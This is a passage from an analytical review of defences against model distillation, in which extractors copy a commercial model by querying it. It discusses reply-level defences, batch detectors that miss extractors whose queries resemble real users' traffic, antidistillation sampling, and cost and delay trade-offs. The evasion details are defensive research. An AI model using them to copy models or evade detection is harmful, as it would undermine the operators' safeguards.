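Javaheri and colleagues conclude from their results that no defence applied to one reply at a time is likely to stop distillation. A researcher and an extractor who ask for the same proof both need its steps. Removing the steps would harm the researcher's work as much as the extractor's, and customers would prefer a competitor whose model shows its working. Javaheri and colleagues argue that operators should instead look for patterns across batches of related queries. This would also cover extractors who want only the grades a model assigns.

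They make an exception for narrow subjects. Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer certain cybersecurity questions, which most customers never ask, and this reportedly hindered a rival's attempt to copy its cyber skills.

The argument is convincing about what reply-level defences can't do, but less convincing about the alternative. The researchers admit that extractors spread their queries over many accounts and locations, and that existing systems probably detect most attacks only after they have happened. Anthropic's bans within two hours suggest that some detection is faster.

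The benchmark also shows that detectors can miss an extractor whose queries resemble normal traffic. Liu and colleagues gave three detectors batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT caught all 20 QEDKS batches, whose generated follow-up questions look unlike normal traffic. Against SeqKD, which drew most of its queries from real users' conversations, MMD caught none and SEAT caught one. PRADA caught one SeqKD batch and no QEDKS batches, and falsely flagged one of four honest batches. Four honest batches are too few to give a useful false positive rate, and 50 queries is far fewer than the 1,500 for which MMD was designed. However, a larger batch won't help if the extractor asks the same questions as everybody else, and the operator then needs evidence from outside the prompts.

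### Whether raising the cost is enough

A defence can be useful without being unbreakable. If it makes a copy more expensive or delays it by several months, some extractors will give up and others will end up copying an outdated model. *Antidistillation is Cheap* makes this argument for its style-steering defence, which it calls a "low-cost deterrent". An extractor who is refused or banned knows immediately to try another account. If the replies instead look normal but are poor training data, the extractor keeps paying for them, and the problem appears only once a student has trained on them.

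The sunk-cost argument is reasonable, but it works best against an extractor who buys all the data before training anything. An extractor who trains a small student model early as a test will lose much less. The approach also requires a detector to select which users get the altered replies.

Anyone who defends a broken defence on these grounds should measure the cost, since student accuracy alone doesn't show it. The natural measure is a ratio:

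cost of reaching a given student score with the defence / cost without it

The cost should cover queries, accounts, clean-up, training and time. None of these studies reports such a ratio. Libon and colleagues treat the attacker's own computing as free because a provider can't control it. This makes sense for testing whether a determined attacker can succeed, but it leaves out one of the costs a deterrent is supposed to raise. Their results allow a rough estimate for queries. At mild strengths of antidistillation sampling, a query budget twice the data budget restored most of the student's accuracy, so the defence roughly doubled what the attacker paid for replies.

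A weak sampling defence is worth more alongside good account enforcement than by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the defence doubles the number of replies an extractor needs from one million to two million. At two cents a reply, this adds $20,000, which is trivial for a company building a large model. If the operator also bans accounts so quickly that each reply effectively costs 22 cents, the doubling adds $220,000 and gives the operator another million chances to catch the extractor.

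The comparison should also include the operator's costs. Product-of-Experts sampling took 64% longer to generate replies on GSM8K, so a service that spends $1 million a month on generation might pay about $640,000 more a month to apply it to every user. Spending that much to add $20,000 to one extractor's costs makes no sense, but it might make sense to apply the defence only to a small number of flagged accounts.

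Reinforcement learning weakens the cost argument further. It is expensive, but an extractor who already planned to use it pays nothing extra. In Javaheri and colleagues' Qwen test, all the students received the same amount of reinforcement learning, so those trained on protected outputs caught up at no extra cost. A defence would still hold back extractors who can't afford that training or whose task has no automatic way to check answers, but they are probably not the ones that worry the largest companies most.

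Delay may be the better argument. If query limits make collecting the replies take two months instead of one, the copy arrives a month later, which could matter when new models appear every few months. An operator who claims this benefit should estimate how long an extractor would take under the limits, including the time to replace banned accounts.

### Small students and frontier services

These tests used open models, mostly small ones, except for the three commercial models in the summaries test. Javaheri and colleagues were able to use reinforcement learning only for students of up to 3 billion parameters. Allouah's and Libon's teams used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The benchmark used a 72-billion-parameter teacher but only 1,000 queries, while the campaigns of 2026 collected millions of exchanges.

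This could bias the results in either direction. A larger student may recover more easily from bad data because it can already recognise sound reasoning. But a frontier teacher can solve problems that the student never solves by itself, and reinforcement learning has no successes to reward on those problems. Copied reasoning would be much more valuable in that case, and a defence that spoiled it could do the student lasting harm. The Llama results hint at this, but a 3-billion-parameter student learning school mathematics is weak evidence about a laboratory copying an agent that works for a day on a software project.

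Javaheri and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger models and for agentic coding, since summaries carry information at any size. They also point out that extractors have targeted some of the smaller commercial models in their study. Reinforcement learning again did better than distillation at 32 billion parameters (93.6% against 91.4%), but they tested no defence at that size.

The evidence is just as limited in subject matter. Apart from the benchmark's mixture of question-answering tasks, nearly all of it comes from mathematics, where a program can mark the answer. Automatic marking makes further training easy and lets an attacker tell good replies from bad. A defence that fails on mathematics could do better on medical advice or long documents, but nobody has shown this.

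A defence's failure in these tests is therefore more informative than its success. If a student model with 3 billion parameters gets around the defence with a little clean-up, a well-funded laboratory probably can too. But if the defence survives, the operator still has to repeat the test with the largest student it can afford, on the tasks its customers pay for.
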